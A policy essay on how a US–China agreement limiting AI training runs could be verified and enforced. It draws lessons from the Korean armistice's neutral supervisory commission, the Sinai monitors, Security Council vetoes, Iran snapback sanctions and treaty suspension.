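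Public evidence shows that there was a small seismic event near Lop Nur, which may have been an explosion. The test ban treaty provides for inspections that could investigate further, but it cannot enter into force until nine more states ratify it, including the United States and China. In October the two governments were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). Such visits might satisfy Washington, but everyone else would still depend on what the two governments chose to publish.

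### What makes a report worth reading

Specific evidence helped outsiders most. DiNanno's speech gave seismologists a date. Once Yeaw had supplied a time, a magnitude and a station, NORSAR published its own analysis within two days. An AI compliance report could similarly name the data centre, give the dates of a training run and estimate the number of chips, though each detail might expose a source.

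It also helps if the government says how sure it is and uses the same scale every year. The annual report does this better than DiNanno's speech, which gave no level of confidence. The law also requires the head of intelligence to formally agree to the report, but not to the speech. Bugos and Masterson (2021), in *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*, note that the April 2021 report covered 2020, the year of the alleged test. Yet Liang calls the speech the first direct American accusation that China had violated the test ban treaty. Officials may have received better intelligence later, kept an earlier finding secret or changed their standard of proof, and outsiders can't tell which.

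Hedged findings attract criticism at home. In *Annual Compliance Report*, Spring and Dodge (2012) called that year's US report "an exercise in ambiguity" and wanted Congress to demand more thorough analysis. More analysis would help, but pressure for firmer verdicts could make the report less reliable if the evidence is weak.

A government gains little by embarrassing an ally, so findings against allies would be some of the best evidence that its reports are fair. The 2025 edition has separate country assessments for Burma, North Korea, Iran, Syria, China, Russia, Armenia, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan. None of these is a treaty ally of the United States, and the United States judged itself fully compliant. Its allies may have broken no agreements that year, but a reader who has never seen the United States criticise an ally cannot tell whether it would report an ally's violation.

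Governments could also publish corrections. The American report usually refers readers to earlier editions for the history of a case. A list of past accusations and what later evidence showed would be much more useful, because other countries could work out how often the accusing government had been right. The list would need to include the mistaken accusations, so the United States would have to explain its false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003, even though it made many of them outside the annual report.

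A government's compliance reports are easier to judge against an independent record. In the testing dispute, Floyd's statements prevented either government's account from being final. Floyd also had to state the 500-tonne detection limit, which China's ambassador ignored. Similarly, if a monitor that watched only large data centres reported no forbidden training, the accused government might cite this as proof that it had no small secret site.

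AI training does not yet have a public record like the seismic record of nuclear tests. If the United States accused a Chinese company of training past the limit, a Norwegian laboratory could not check the accusation against its own data. Readers would therefore have to take an American report on AI more on trust than one on nuclear tests, unless the agreement gave outsiders access to measurements from inside the data centres.

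### How China publishes its views

China does not appear to publish an annual report on how well other countries keep arms control agreements. Its government answers accusations through ambassadors, foreign ministry spokesmen and state newspapers, as in China Daily's *Beijing refutes US nuclear test accusations* (Zhou, 2026). It also publishes occasional policy papers. The latest on arms control, from November 2025, restated China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first but explained little about why it is building so many, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025). DiNanno dismissed it as "insufficient".

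A third country can learn China's position from these statements, but they seldom include evidence about American conduct that it could check. They also tend to follow an American accusation, so they look like retaliation even when the criticism is fair. China could publish a regular report, as its commerce ministry has done since 2023 on how well the United States follows world trade rules.

An AI agreement could require both governments to publish findings on each other's compliance every year, on the same day and using the same grading scale. Neither could then write its report as a reply to the other's. Both might still exaggerate, but other countries could compare the two reports point by point.

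## Neutral countries as verifiers: the supervisory commission in Korea

The United States and China could ask a few outside countries to check their compliance. If they checked each other instead, each would be judging its rival, even if they published their reports on the same day. A panel of four or five countries would be easier to set up than an inspectorate with a hundred members, and other governments might trust its findings more than an accusation by either rival.

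In 1953, the two sides in the Korean War agreed to have a commission of neutral countries verify their armistice, but its inspections lasted less than three years. An American general commanded one side and Chinese troops made up much of the other, so this is probably the closest precedent for neutral verification between the United States and China.

### How each side chose its neutrals

The UN Command, the American-led force fighting for South Korea, first wanted each side to inspect the other without restrictions. The northern side refused, and in December 1951 it instead proposed inspectors from neutral countries who would work only at agreed ports, according to *Die Schweiz und die NNSC* (Zala, Steiner and Bär, 2023), a collection of Swiss diplomatic documents.

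The UN Command nominated Sweden, Switzerland and Norway. North Korea and China nominated Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union. The UN Command would not accept the Soviet Union as neutral, and in May 1952 the two sides agreed on two countries each, dropping both Norway and the Soviet Union.

The armistice defined a neutral country as one whose combat forces had not fought in Korea. Poland and Czechoslovakia met this definition, though both had communist governments allied to the Soviet Union. The Swiss government was uneasy about its own position, and its foreign minister, Max Petitpierre, told his colleagues that Switzerland would be among "the neutrals of a warring party". Switzerland accepted the role on condition that both sides treated it as impartial.

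### What the armistice asked of them

The *Armistice Agreement for the Restoration of the South Korean State* (1953) prohibited both sides from building up their forces in Korea. Each side could bring in up to 35,000 soldiers a month, but only to replace others one for one, and could replace worn-out weapons one for one with weapons of the same type. These soldiers and weapons could enter only through ten ports, five on each side, and each side had to report every shipment of weapons.

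The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission had four members, one senior officer from each neutral country. It started with twenty inspection teams. Ten watched the ports, and ten mobile teams waited in reserve to investigate reported violations elsewhere. Every team needed at least four officers, half of them from Sweden or Switzerland and half from Poland or Czechoslovakia. A sub-team of two needed one officer from each pair of countries.

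If one side suspected a violation, its senior delegate could ask the supervisory commission to send a mobile team. The team would report what it found, and the commission would evaluate the report and pass its findings to a separate Military Armistice Commission. There, five officers from each side would settle the matter by negotiation, without a chairman.

The supervisory commission could act whenever equal numbers from the two pairs of countries were present, but the armistice provided no way to break a tie between them at any stage. The negotiators avoided this problem on another commission, which dealt with prisoners who refused to go home. It included the same four countries, with India added as chair, and decided by majority vote.

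### Apples and scrap metal

The teams that reached North Korea in August 1953 depended on their hosts for almost everything they learned. *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson 2006) reports that they had to give two hours' notice, saw only the transports that North Korean officials had announced, and could not examine original documents. At Manpo they checked about four trains a week, and the contents always matched the declarations exactly, but this means little because the North Koreans had chosen the trains.

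Sven Grafström, who led the Swedish delegation, visited the border town of Sinuiju that November. His party of about thirty saw boxes of apples at one railway station and scrap metal at another. He thought effective control would take at least a hundred inspection sites on each side instead of five. With four officers at each site, that would have required 800, half of them from Sweden and Switzerland. The Swiss army was already struggling to find officers who could leave their civilian jobs for six months.

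An AI agreement that counted chips only at agreed ports would have the same weakness, because smugglers would avoid them.

The UN Command was more open at first, though Grafström found its reports careless. From April 1954 it imposed restrictions like those in the North and stopped showing inspectors original documents. Fritz Real, who led the Swiss delegation in 1956, wrote in his final report, *Schlussbericht des Chefs der schweizerischen NNSC-Delegation, Minister Real* (published in 2023), that the restrictions in the southern ports were by then "massive". The UN Command wanted to avoid clashes between the inspectors and hostile South Koreans, and it sometimes offered a view from a helicopter instead of an inspection on the ground.

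Real thought these restrictions were hard to reconcile with the armistice. His criticism is credible because it was aimed at the side that had nominated his country. He was also suspicious of his Polish and Czechoslovak colleagues. They insisted on inspecting every announced shipment in the North, and he thought they might be collecting evidence that inspections were more effective there than in the South.

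### A tip about jet fighters

On 12 October 1953 the UN Command asked for a mobile team to visit the airfield at Uiju, near the Chinese border, because it had intelligence that North Korea had secretly brought in jet fighters in transport containers. The Polish and Czechoslovak members asked how that could have been possible and refused to send anyone. They claimed that a side could reject a mobile team, although the armistice gave neither side that right. Because every team needed officers from both pairs of countries, their refusal held up the inspection.

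When a team finally went, it searched the airfield but not the surrounding area and found no containers. It still had to establish whether the fighters at the base had been there since the war, which was legal, or had arrived afterwards. The Swiss member asked the base commander for the flight log, but he immediately refused. The Czechoslovak members then proposed reporting that the aircraft had been there during the war. The Swedes and Swiss would not agree, so the commission sent no report.

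In 1993 the IAEA's Board treated North Korea's refusal to admit inspectors as a violation in itself. The supervisory commission could not easily have done the same, because at least one of North Korea's nominees would have had to agree.

The commission did no better with northern accusations. In August 1953 it investigated a claim that the UN Command had obstructed North Korean Red Cross delegates in three prison camps, and again it could not agree on a report. In November 1956 the Swiss and Swedish members rejected a northern request for an inspection, according to the US State Department's *CINCUNC Views on NNSC and Paragraph 13(d) of the Korean Armistice Agreement*. They may have had a good reason, since the UN Command had stopped allowing inspections by then. But to a government in neither bloc, each pair of members would have seemed to be protecting the side that chose it.

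The Swiss had not wanted to keep backing the Swedes. Zala and colleagues write that the Swiss felt they had to do so to maintain a balance, because the Polish and Czechoslovak members always coordinated their positions.

### The end of inspections

By January 1955 the American general leading the UN Command wanted to abolish the commission. South Korea's government was even more hostile. Its police chief encouraged the Polish and Czechoslovak members to leave the country, since nobody could guarantee their safety.

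On 31 May 1956, General Robert Gard, the UN Command's chief delegate at the armistice talks, suspended the rules that allowed inspections in South Korea. He complained that the North had filed only 162 reports on combat equipment, while the UN Command had filed 1,969. He also accused the Polish and Czechoslovak members of blocking inspections, but did not mention the UN Command's own restrictions. The British government defended the decision in Parliament, complaining that the UN Command had carried an "inequitable burden" (Hansard, 1956).

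The two totals prove little, because one army may have replaced more equipment than the other. Gard's complaint that the northern reports never mentioned aircraft was more serious, but the commission had no evidence of its own to test it against. According to Jonsson, even American officials found northern violations hard to prove.

On the evening of 8 June, Gard informed the commission that the suspension would take effect the next day. Its members met after midnight and agreed unanimously to withdraw the remaining teams from both North and South Korea. The armistice required both sides to agree to any change, so Jonsson considers the suspension a violation. Real wrote that the commission had no authority to judge whether it was one, and probably too little information to do so.

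The ban on new weapons stayed in force for another year, but there was nobody to check it. In May 1957 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced that the United States would bring atomic warheads to South Korea. At a meeting on 21 June, the UN Command declared that it would no longer observe the ban until "the relative military balance has been restored" and the North had shown it would comply. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting also quotes the northern delegate, who accused the Americans of wanting a base for "atomic warfare".

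The Polish and Czechoslovak members wanted the commission to condemn the decision, while the Swedish and Swiss members argued that this was outside its mandate. Other governments therefore heard two opposing accounts but got no finding from the commission. The UN Command may well have been right that the North was rearming, but it also wanted to bring in weapons that the armistice prohibited.

### What is left of the commission

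After 1957 the commission did little more than process reports on troop movements, yet both sides came to value it. The South's attitude improved once the commission was no longer an obstacle to rearmament. Jonsson believes its presence helped keep the peace, and cites appreciative remarks by officers on both sides. Those remarks are weak evidence that it did, because the two armies facing each other across the line also discouraged another war.

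The Swiss government wanted to leave the commission as early as 1954. But the United States and South Korea wanted the commission dissolved, so resigning would have looked like doing them a favour. Any neutral country that verified an AI agreement could find it hard to leave for the same reason, unless the agreement set an end date for the country's role.

When Czechoslovakia split in 1993, North Korea refused to recognise the Czech Republic as its successor on the commission, according to Charles University's *Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission and Repatriation Commission*. In early 1995, North Korea forced out the Polish delegation. Both countries had given up communism by then, and North Korea evidently did not want neutral members that were no longer its allies.

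Poland kept its seat and sends two officers about twice a year, according to the Swedish Armed Forces' *South Korea, NNSC*. Five Swedish and five Swiss officers are there permanently. They inspect military units on the southern side, observe exercises and investigate incidents, but they have no contact with the North. When The Korea Times (2015) visited, the officers were meeting every Tuesday and leaving copies of the minutes in a mailbox for the North Korean army.

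The UN Command still judges violations itself. In September 2026, after investigating with the South Korean military, it found that the explosion of a North Korean mine on the southern side of the demilitarised zone had violated the armistice (Park 2026, *UN Command says DMZ blast involving North Korean mine violated armistice*).

### American monitors in the Sinai

Egypt and Israel had much more success with outside monitors. Two years after their 1973 war, they agreed that Israel would pull back from two mountain passes in the Sinai desert, leaving a buffer zone controlled by UN troops. Each side kept one surveillance station near the passes. Up to 200 American civilians ran three smaller stations and several fields of sensors that could detect approaching vehicles.

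The Americans also checked what went in and out of the Egyptian and Israeli stations. If they saw armed forces moving into the passes, they had to tell both governments and the UN force immediately. American aircraft photographed the area regularly, and both governments received the results. Egypt could therefore see much the same evidence as Israel, even if its own intelligence services were weaker.

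The 1979 peace treaty returned all of the Sinai to Egypt and limited the forces each country could keep near the border. The two governments had expected UN troops to supervise this, but Soviet opposition in the Security Council prevented it. The United States instead helped them set up an independent organisation, the Multinational Force and Observers, which began work in April 1982.

Soldiers from several countries watch the border area, while civilian observers, most of them American, inspect Egyptian and Israeli forces. The observers inspect at least twice a month, and within 48 hours if either government asks. Once they confirm a violation, the government responsible has 48 hours to correct it. They work under a single director-general whom both governments have accepted, so they don't need a vote to visit a base or report what they find.

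The organisation cannot punish anyone, and the two governments negotiate over disputes. The peace treaty also allowed for arbitration, and they used it when they could not agree on the border at Taba, a small resort on the Red Sea. The panel had five members, one each from Egypt, Israel, Sweden, Switzerland and France. In 1988 it ruled mainly for Egypt, and Israel handed over Taba the following year. The Swedish and Swiss arbitrators could settle this dispute partly because both governments had accepted them and the panel had an odd number of members.

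### Why the Sinai was easier

The parties' interests probably mattered most. Egypt wanted its territory back and Israel wanted no large army near its border, so both gained by keeping the treaty. In Korea, both sides wanted to rearm. The Sinai case is therefore weak evidence that outside monitors could restrain a government determined to cheat.

Monitors also had better access, because they could travel through open desert, where tanks are hard to hide, instead of waiting at five ports for their hosts to announce a train. The two governments also let them report what they saw without first getting several countries to agree.

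The United States also had influence over both governments. It gave both large amounts of aid after the treaty, and neither government wanted American observers to catch it breaking the rules. No country had similar influence over both sides in Korea.

The American monitors in the Sinai were not neutral in the usual sense, since the United States was Israel's main arms supplier, but Egypt accepted them because it wanted American help. Sweden and Switzerland had a much better claim to neutrality in Korea, but North Korea and China had not chosen them. So whether both parties have accepted a verifier seems to matter more than whether it is neutral.

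### Which countries could check an AI agreement

No country has the kind of influence over the United States and China that Washington had over Egypt and Israel. A small panel might still appeal to Washington and Beijing. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, notes that the two governments disagree about how far the United Nations should oversee AI. A panel outside the UN would avoid that disagreement.

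No one appears to have published a proposal for a few neutral countries to verify a US–China agreement on AI. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* comes closest. It suggests that a neutral technical body could set standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control, and that authorised auditors could test models against them before release. This could work without choosing any neutral countries, but it would not verify a limit on training, because an auditor can test a finished model without learning how many operations went into training it or whether the company has another model that it never submitted.

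If the two governments did want a panel of countries, they would do better to start with a long list and each strike out the countries they distrusted than to each appoint their own members, as the two sides did in Korea. Every remaining member would then have the consent of both. Adding a fifth country to a panel like Korea's could break ties, but if the other four always supported their sponsors, the fifth would decide every case alone and both powers would put pressure on it.

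Few countries with enough expertise might be acceptable to both the US and China. China would probably reject Sweden, which joined NATO in 2024. India chaired the 1953 commission on Korean War prisoners but has since fought a border war with China. Singapore and Switzerland look more promising. Singapore has close ties with both powers and its own AI safety institute, though it hosts American warships.

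Switzerland has engineers who have trained a large model. In 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, whose largest version has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

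This is about six times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Swiss engineers would understand the work they were checking, but the limit would prevent them from training another model of the same size to keep up their skills.

Switzerland and Singapore would find it hard to stay independent because their researchers rely heavily on American chips. In January 2025 the United States announced a rule that would have capped sales of advanced chips to most countries, including these two. It dropped the rule in May, but a government that had just ruled against Washington would have reason to fear new limits. China could apply similar pressure through trade, particularly to Singapore.

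A narrower job would require fewer experts and leave less room for pressure. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that would check training records without revealing them. It could be in Switzerland or Singapore, with local engineers running it. They would send every result to Washington and Beijing at the same time, just as the Americans in the Sinai reported to both sides at once. Other governments would have more reason to believe the results if the engineers could publish them without either power's permission.

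If a company refused to hand over its records, as the commander at Uiju refused to show his flight log, the engineers would need the right to report that refusal on their own authority.

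## When the accused can veto: the limits of Security Council referral

Engineers or inspectors could report that the United States or China had broken an AI agreement, but they could not make either country comply. In multilateral regimes, the usual next step is for the inspectorate's governing board to refer a finding of non-compliance to the UN Security Council.

The IAEA can do little by itself to punish a violation. Its Board can withdraw technical help, and a conference of all its members can suspend a country's membership privileges on the Board's recommendation. The Security Council can order every UN member to stop selling the offender weapons or to freeze its assets. The IAEA's statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Council, but in practice the Board chooses when. It found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 and did not vote to report Iran to the Council until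 9 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

### The veto argument

The Council has 15 members, of which five (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent. A resolution passes if at least nine members vote for it and no permanent member votes against it. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution can abstain without blocking it.

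Applied to an AI agreement, these rules lead to an awkward result:

1. The Council can impose binding measures only if no permanent member votes against them.
2. The United States and China are permanent members.
3. Either would vote against measures aimed at itself.
4. The Council therefore cannot impose binding measures on either.

Step 3 is a fairly safe prediction. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a draft resolution that deplored its invasion of Ukraine, and the Council has never imposed sanctions on a permanent member.

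The veto is a bigger problem for a US–China agreement than for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most of the countries that the IAEA inspects have no veto, so the Council can at least sometimes punish them. An AI agreement would mainly restrict two countries, and both could veto any attempt by the Council to punish them. This rules out only coercion by the Council. An inspectorate could still reach a finding, and other governments could act on it.

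### What the Council has done with findings

None of the main cases involved an accusation against a permanent member, so they show only how China and Russia voted on accusations against other states.

| Year | Question before the Council | China | Russia | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Calling on North Korea to comply | Abstained | For | Passed, with no penalty |
| 2006 | Sanctions on Iran | For | For | Passed |
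| 2011 | Syria's undeclared reactor | No vote | No vote | No action |
| 2017 | Renewing the inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria | Abstained | Against | Failed |
| 2024 | Renewing the expert panel on North Korea | Abstained | Against | Failed |
| 2026 | Renewing the expert panel on Iran | Against | Against | Failed |

The Council's first response to North Korea was mild. Resolution 825 called on North Korea to honour its obligations, asked the IAEA's head to keep consulting with the country, and urged other countries to encourage it to reply positively. The resolution passed with 13 votes in favour, with China and Pakistan abstaining (UN Security Council, 1993). China would probably have vetoed a tougher text.

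The Council imposed sanctions on North Korea only in October 2006, after the country's first nuclear test. China and Russia voted for that resolution and for the nine that followed by 2017. North Korea fired more than 120 ballistic missiles over the same period, according to a report published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, so even sanctions that every permanent member supported did not stop the launches.

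Referral worked better against Iran. The IAEA reported Iran to the Council in February 2006, and on 23 December all 15 members voted for resolution 1737, which told Iran to suspend uranium enrichment and imposed sanctions. The resolution also set up a committee that had to report to the Council every 90 days (Security Council Report, *June 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026). Iran kept enriching uranium for years but accepted limits in 2015. The Council's sanctions were probably one reason, though the United States and Europe had added much harsher ones of their own. China or Russia could have protected Iran by vetoing the Council's measures.

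China and Russia did protect Syria. In June 2011 the IAEA's Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria to the Security Council for its undeclared reactor, according to diplomats quoted by Naharnet. China and Russia both voted against. Carnegie Endowment (2011) correctly predicted that the Council would therefore do nothing. Neither country had to cast a veto, because the other members knew that a proposal for sanctions would be vetoed. The number of vetoes cast therefore understates how much the veto power prevents. The inspectors' later work in Syria showed that the Board's finding was correct.

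### Vetoes against investigators

Since 2017, permanent members have also used the veto to end investigations. In August 2015, with support from both Russia and the United States, the Council set up a team to identify who was carrying out chemical attacks in Syria. Russia turned against the team after it placed some of the blame on the Syrian government, Russia's ally, and demanded substantial changes to how the team worked, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*.

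On 16 November 2017, 11 Security Council members voted to extend the team's mandate for another year, but Russia vetoed the draft. Bolivia offered a different text, which also failed. The next day Japan proposed a 30-day extension, and Russia vetoed that too. The mandate ran out that night.

In June 2018, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention got around the Security Council veto by voting 82 to 24 to let the convention's own organisation identify attackers. Russia voted against but had no veto there. This matters for designing an AI inspectorate because a single permanent member could end the 2015 team by vetoing the renewal of its mandate, whereas the convention's organisation gets its mandate and budget from its members.

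No treaty organisation could step in so easily when Russia ended the monitoring of sanctions on North Korea. Since 2009, a panel of eight experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General had tracked how well countries applied the sanctions. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the panel's renewal. The United States, France, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom said Russia wanted to silence investigations into its own violations as well as North Korea's (Japan's Mission to the UN, *Joint Statement Following Russia's Veto of the Mandate Renewal*, 2024). Russia was by then using North Korean missiles in Ukraine.

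Eleven countries set up a replacement that October, called the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) lists its members as the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. Russia cannot veto the team's reports, but the team consists only of the United States and its friends. The UN panel had included Russian and Chinese experts, so a government in Jakarta or Brasília could treat its findings as agreed between rivals. North Korea calls the new team's activities illegal and irrelevant to the United Nations, according to Daily Maverick's *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says*. An outsider should probably read the team's reports much as it would read an American compliance report, with the added reassurance that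 ten other governments endorsed them.

The United States has also cast many vetoes on behalf of a partner, mostly to protect Israel from criticism. In a dispute about AI, the United States and China might therefore each have to consider how the other's partners on the Council would vote, as well as the other's own vote.

### Making the accused abstain

Article 27 of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on certain decisions about that dispute, which seems to counter the veto argument.

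The rule that a party to a dispute must abstain covers only decisions on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI of the Charter, which lets the Council investigate and make recommendations. The Council's power to order sanctions comes from Chapter VII, under which the accused may vote. Council members have also mostly ignored the rule for decades, partly because they can avoid it by calling a dispute a "situation".

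The rule would help only a little even if everyone obeyed it. Suppose the United States accused China of a forbidden training run and asked the Council to investigate. As parties to the dispute, both would have to abstain. Nine of the remaining 13 members would have to vote in favour, and Russia could still veto the investigation on China's behalf. If China accused the United States, Britain or France could do the same for the United States. Even if the Council approved an investigation, the investigators would still need the accused government to let them into its data centres.

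### Explaining a veto to everyone else

Since 2022 the UN General Assembly has had to hold a debate within ten working days whenever a permanent member casts a veto. No state has a veto in the Assembly, but it can only recommend sanctions.

Such a debate lets third states hear both sides and respond. When the Assembly met on 1 October to discuss the 2026 vetoes of the Iran panel, Britain's ambassador said the sanctions remained binding on every country, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate*. JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel* reported that the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, announced that the United States would form its own monitoring panel and invite others to join. He did not explain how the panel would work. Russia and China had to defend their votes in public,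 but nothing required them to change their position.

The General Assembly can also vote on the underlying accusation. In March 2022, after Russia's veto, 141 countries voted to deplore the invasion of Ukraine and five voted against. Russia kept fighting, but the vote showed every government how isolated Russia was. A similar vote on an AI violation would be much more useful if members had an inspectorate's finding to consider. Without one, they would mostly be choosing whether to side with the United States or China.

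### Snapback

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal came up with a cleverer method. Iran wanted the Council to lift its sanctions. The United States and its allies feared that if Iran then cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore them.

Normally the Council votes on whether to impose sanctions, so a veto prevents them. The negotiators arranged for it to vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, so a veto would restore them. The procedure, known as snapback and contained in resolution 2231, had three steps:

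1. A country taking part in the deal notifies the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran.
2. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that continues the sanctions relief.
3. If it adopts none, the earlier sanctions return automatically.

Britain, France and Germany started the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025. On 19 September, only China, Russia, Algeria and Pakistan voted to continue the sanctions relief, which needed nine votes (Mishra, 2025). Nine members voted against. A second attempt to extend the relief failed by the same margin a week later, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

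The relief would have ended even if nobody had held a veto, since only four members supported continuing it. But the new procedure still mattered, because if the three European countries had needed to propose fresh sanctions, Russia or China could have vetoed them.

Russia and China refused to recognise the result. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* summarises their case. They pointed out that the United States had abandoned the deal in 2018, and Russia argued that the Europeans had also broken it, so none of them had the right to invoke it. They also say that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the old sanctions ended with it.

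The argument about expiry depends on the one about rights, because under its own terms the resolution would not expire on schedule if the old sanctions had already returned. On rights, Britain, France and Germany seem to have the stronger position, though no court has ruled on it. They had not left the deal, and the resolution let any participant trigger snapback, whether or not it had kept its own commitments. The argument against them still has some force, because they had themselves rejected an American attempt to trigger snapback in 2020 on the ground that the United States had left the deal.

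### Sanctions without anyone to run them

The Europeans were right about the law but still did not get working sanctions. The sanctions came back automatically, but the Council has to agree on a chair for the committee that oversees them, and Russia and China refused. By August 2026, the dispute had helped leave the Council without agreed chairs for its subsidiary bodies for a record eight months, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026).

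Snapback was also supposed to revive a panel of experts. The UN Secretariat proposed eight candidates in April, and diplomats said China and Russia rejected them. On 17 September the two countries vetoed an American draft that would have extended the panel's mandate for another year, although 11 members supported it. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reports both events.

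The United States claims that Iran has exported arms to Russia and that Russia sent Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025. The panel would have investigated claims like these, but other governments now have to judge them without it.

Snapback would be hard to adapt to an AI agreement. The Council has no sanctions on the United States or China to restore, so it would have to write some in advance, with both countries' consent. Russia and China accepted snapback for Iran in 2015, but refused to recognize it when the Europeans used it. Both would have much stronger reasons to resist sanctions on China. Sanctions on either country would also require others to cut trade with one of the world's two largest economies, which many could not afford.

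Snapback would be easy to abuse, too. Under the Iran deal, one participant's complaint was enough to start the process, even without a finding by the IAEA. If an AI agreement copied this, the United States could accuse China on weak evidence and then veto the resolution that would have spared China from sanctions. China could do the same in return. Negotiators could prevent this by requiring an inspectorate to confirm a violation before the process could start.

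### Whether referral is pointless

Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the IAEA's 2026 referral of Iran to the Security Council "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). He expected Russia and China to block Western pressure there. If referral is futile against Iran, it should be even more so against the United States or China, which can each veto Council resolutions.

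Referral is close to useless for getting sanctions on either rival, but it can still lead to a Council meeting, because a permanent member can't veto a procedural decision such as whether to hold one. The Council met on 27 October to discuss Iran's referral after 11 members voted to go ahead and Russia and China voted against, according to *مجلس الأمن الدولي يعقد اجتماعًا بشأن الملف النووي الإيراني* (2026) from Al-Ahed News, a partisan Lebanese outlet relaying Iran's official news agency. So an AI inspectorate could probably get a hearing as long as nine members wanted one, even if the United States and China both objected.

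Every government can also still use the finding after the Council has failed to act. The IAEA's conclusion about Syria's reactor led to no Council action in 2011, but it kept the case open. When a new Syrian government let inspectors in, they already knew which places to visit and which questions to ask.

A finding can also support a legal response. International law lets a wronged country take countermeasures, meaning it can temporarily break one of its own obligations to the wrongdoer to make it comply. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions in 2001. Countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury and must not involve force. The wronged country normally has to ask the other to comply and offer to negotiate first, and it must end the countermeasures once the other complies.

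Suppose the United States had promised to sell China a set number of chips each year, and an inspectorate found that a Chinese company had trained a model past the agreed limit with Beijing's approval. The United States could withhold the chips until China stopped. If the accusation were false, the United States would itself have broken the agreement. It would run this risk even without an inspectorate, but an independent finding makes a mistake less likely and the response easier to defend.

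Brazil would be in a weaker legal position because the Commission left open whether a country can take countermeasures when the wrong was mainly done to another country. An AI treaty could settle this by stating that a violation injures every member. Even without such a clause, Brazil could withdraw a favour it did not owe, for example by refusing to let a Chinese company build a new data centre.

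Governments can misuse findings too. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance. The finding did not authorise an attack, but Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote* reported that Iran's envoy called the timing proof of a "hidden agenda". Since the attack, Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. Fear of nuclear war would make an attack on American or Chinese data centres much less likely. But a government that expected its rival to use a finding as an excuse for sabotage or a cyberattack would still have a reason to obstruct inspectors.

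### Suspending one's own obligations

If the United States and China checked each other without an inspectorate, the injured side would have a quicker remedy than Security Council referral. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, one party to a two-party treaty can suspend or end it if the other commits a serious breach. China has joined the convention. The United States hasn't ratified it but accepts most of its rules as customary law.

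No one can veto a government's decision to suspend its own obligations under a treaty, and the injured government can act on secret intelligence. But suspension does not necessarily bring the other side back into compliance. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied it, and years of talks failed to settle the matter. The United States suspended its obligations on 2 February 2019 and left the treaty six months later. Sixteen days after that, it tested a missile with a range the treaty had prohibited. Suspension freed the United States from a limit it thought Russia was ignoring, but European countries lost the treaty's protection.

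Whether the threat of suspension deters cheating depends on how much the cheater values the other side's restraint. Suppose a country gains *g* for every month that it cheats unnoticed. After *d* months its rival finds out and suspends the limit, which costs the cheater *c* a month for the rest of a period of *T* months. Cheating does not pay as long as

*g* × *d* < *c* × (*T* − *d*).

With the invented values *g* = 4, *c* = 1 and *T* = 60, the rival has to notice the cheating within 12 months. If the cheater cares less about the limit, so that *c* is only 0.25, the rival has about three and a half months. If the cheater would prefer no limit, suspension gives it what it wants.

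For AI, suspension could also increase the danger that the agreement was meant to reduce. If China trained one model past the limit and the United States responded by training its own, there would be two such models. A smaller response might be wiser, such as withholding promised chips or money, or no longer sending data, as the United States did under New START in 2023. Stopping the data would be the easiest to reverse, but it would also leave China less able to check whether the United States was still complying.

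An inspectorate's finding could show a third country, such as Indonesia, that the suspension was justified, but it might also encourage that country to abandon its own limit. The Vienna Convention lets any member of a multilateral treaty suspend its obligations if one member's breach radically changes the position of all the others, and a forbidden training run might well qualify. Indonesia could then argue that it was also free to carry out such a run.

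Negotiators could reduce this pressure by writing penalties into the AI treaty, which would give members an option besides suspending the limit or going to the Security Council. For example, a violator could lose its share of jointly owned computing capacity until inspectors confirmed that the violation had stopped. Without going through the Security Council, the treaty's own council could order this penalty, as long as the accused had no veto there.

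## Draft AI treaties that combine the two arrangements

MIRI has published two draft treaties. Both would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, make governments declare almost every large group of AI chips, and set up a council to judge violations. The first would create an international inspectorate. The second would leave the main decisions to the United States and China and, unlike the first, would let an accused power veto a finding or a penalty. The training limit and detection estimates used earlier come from the second draft.

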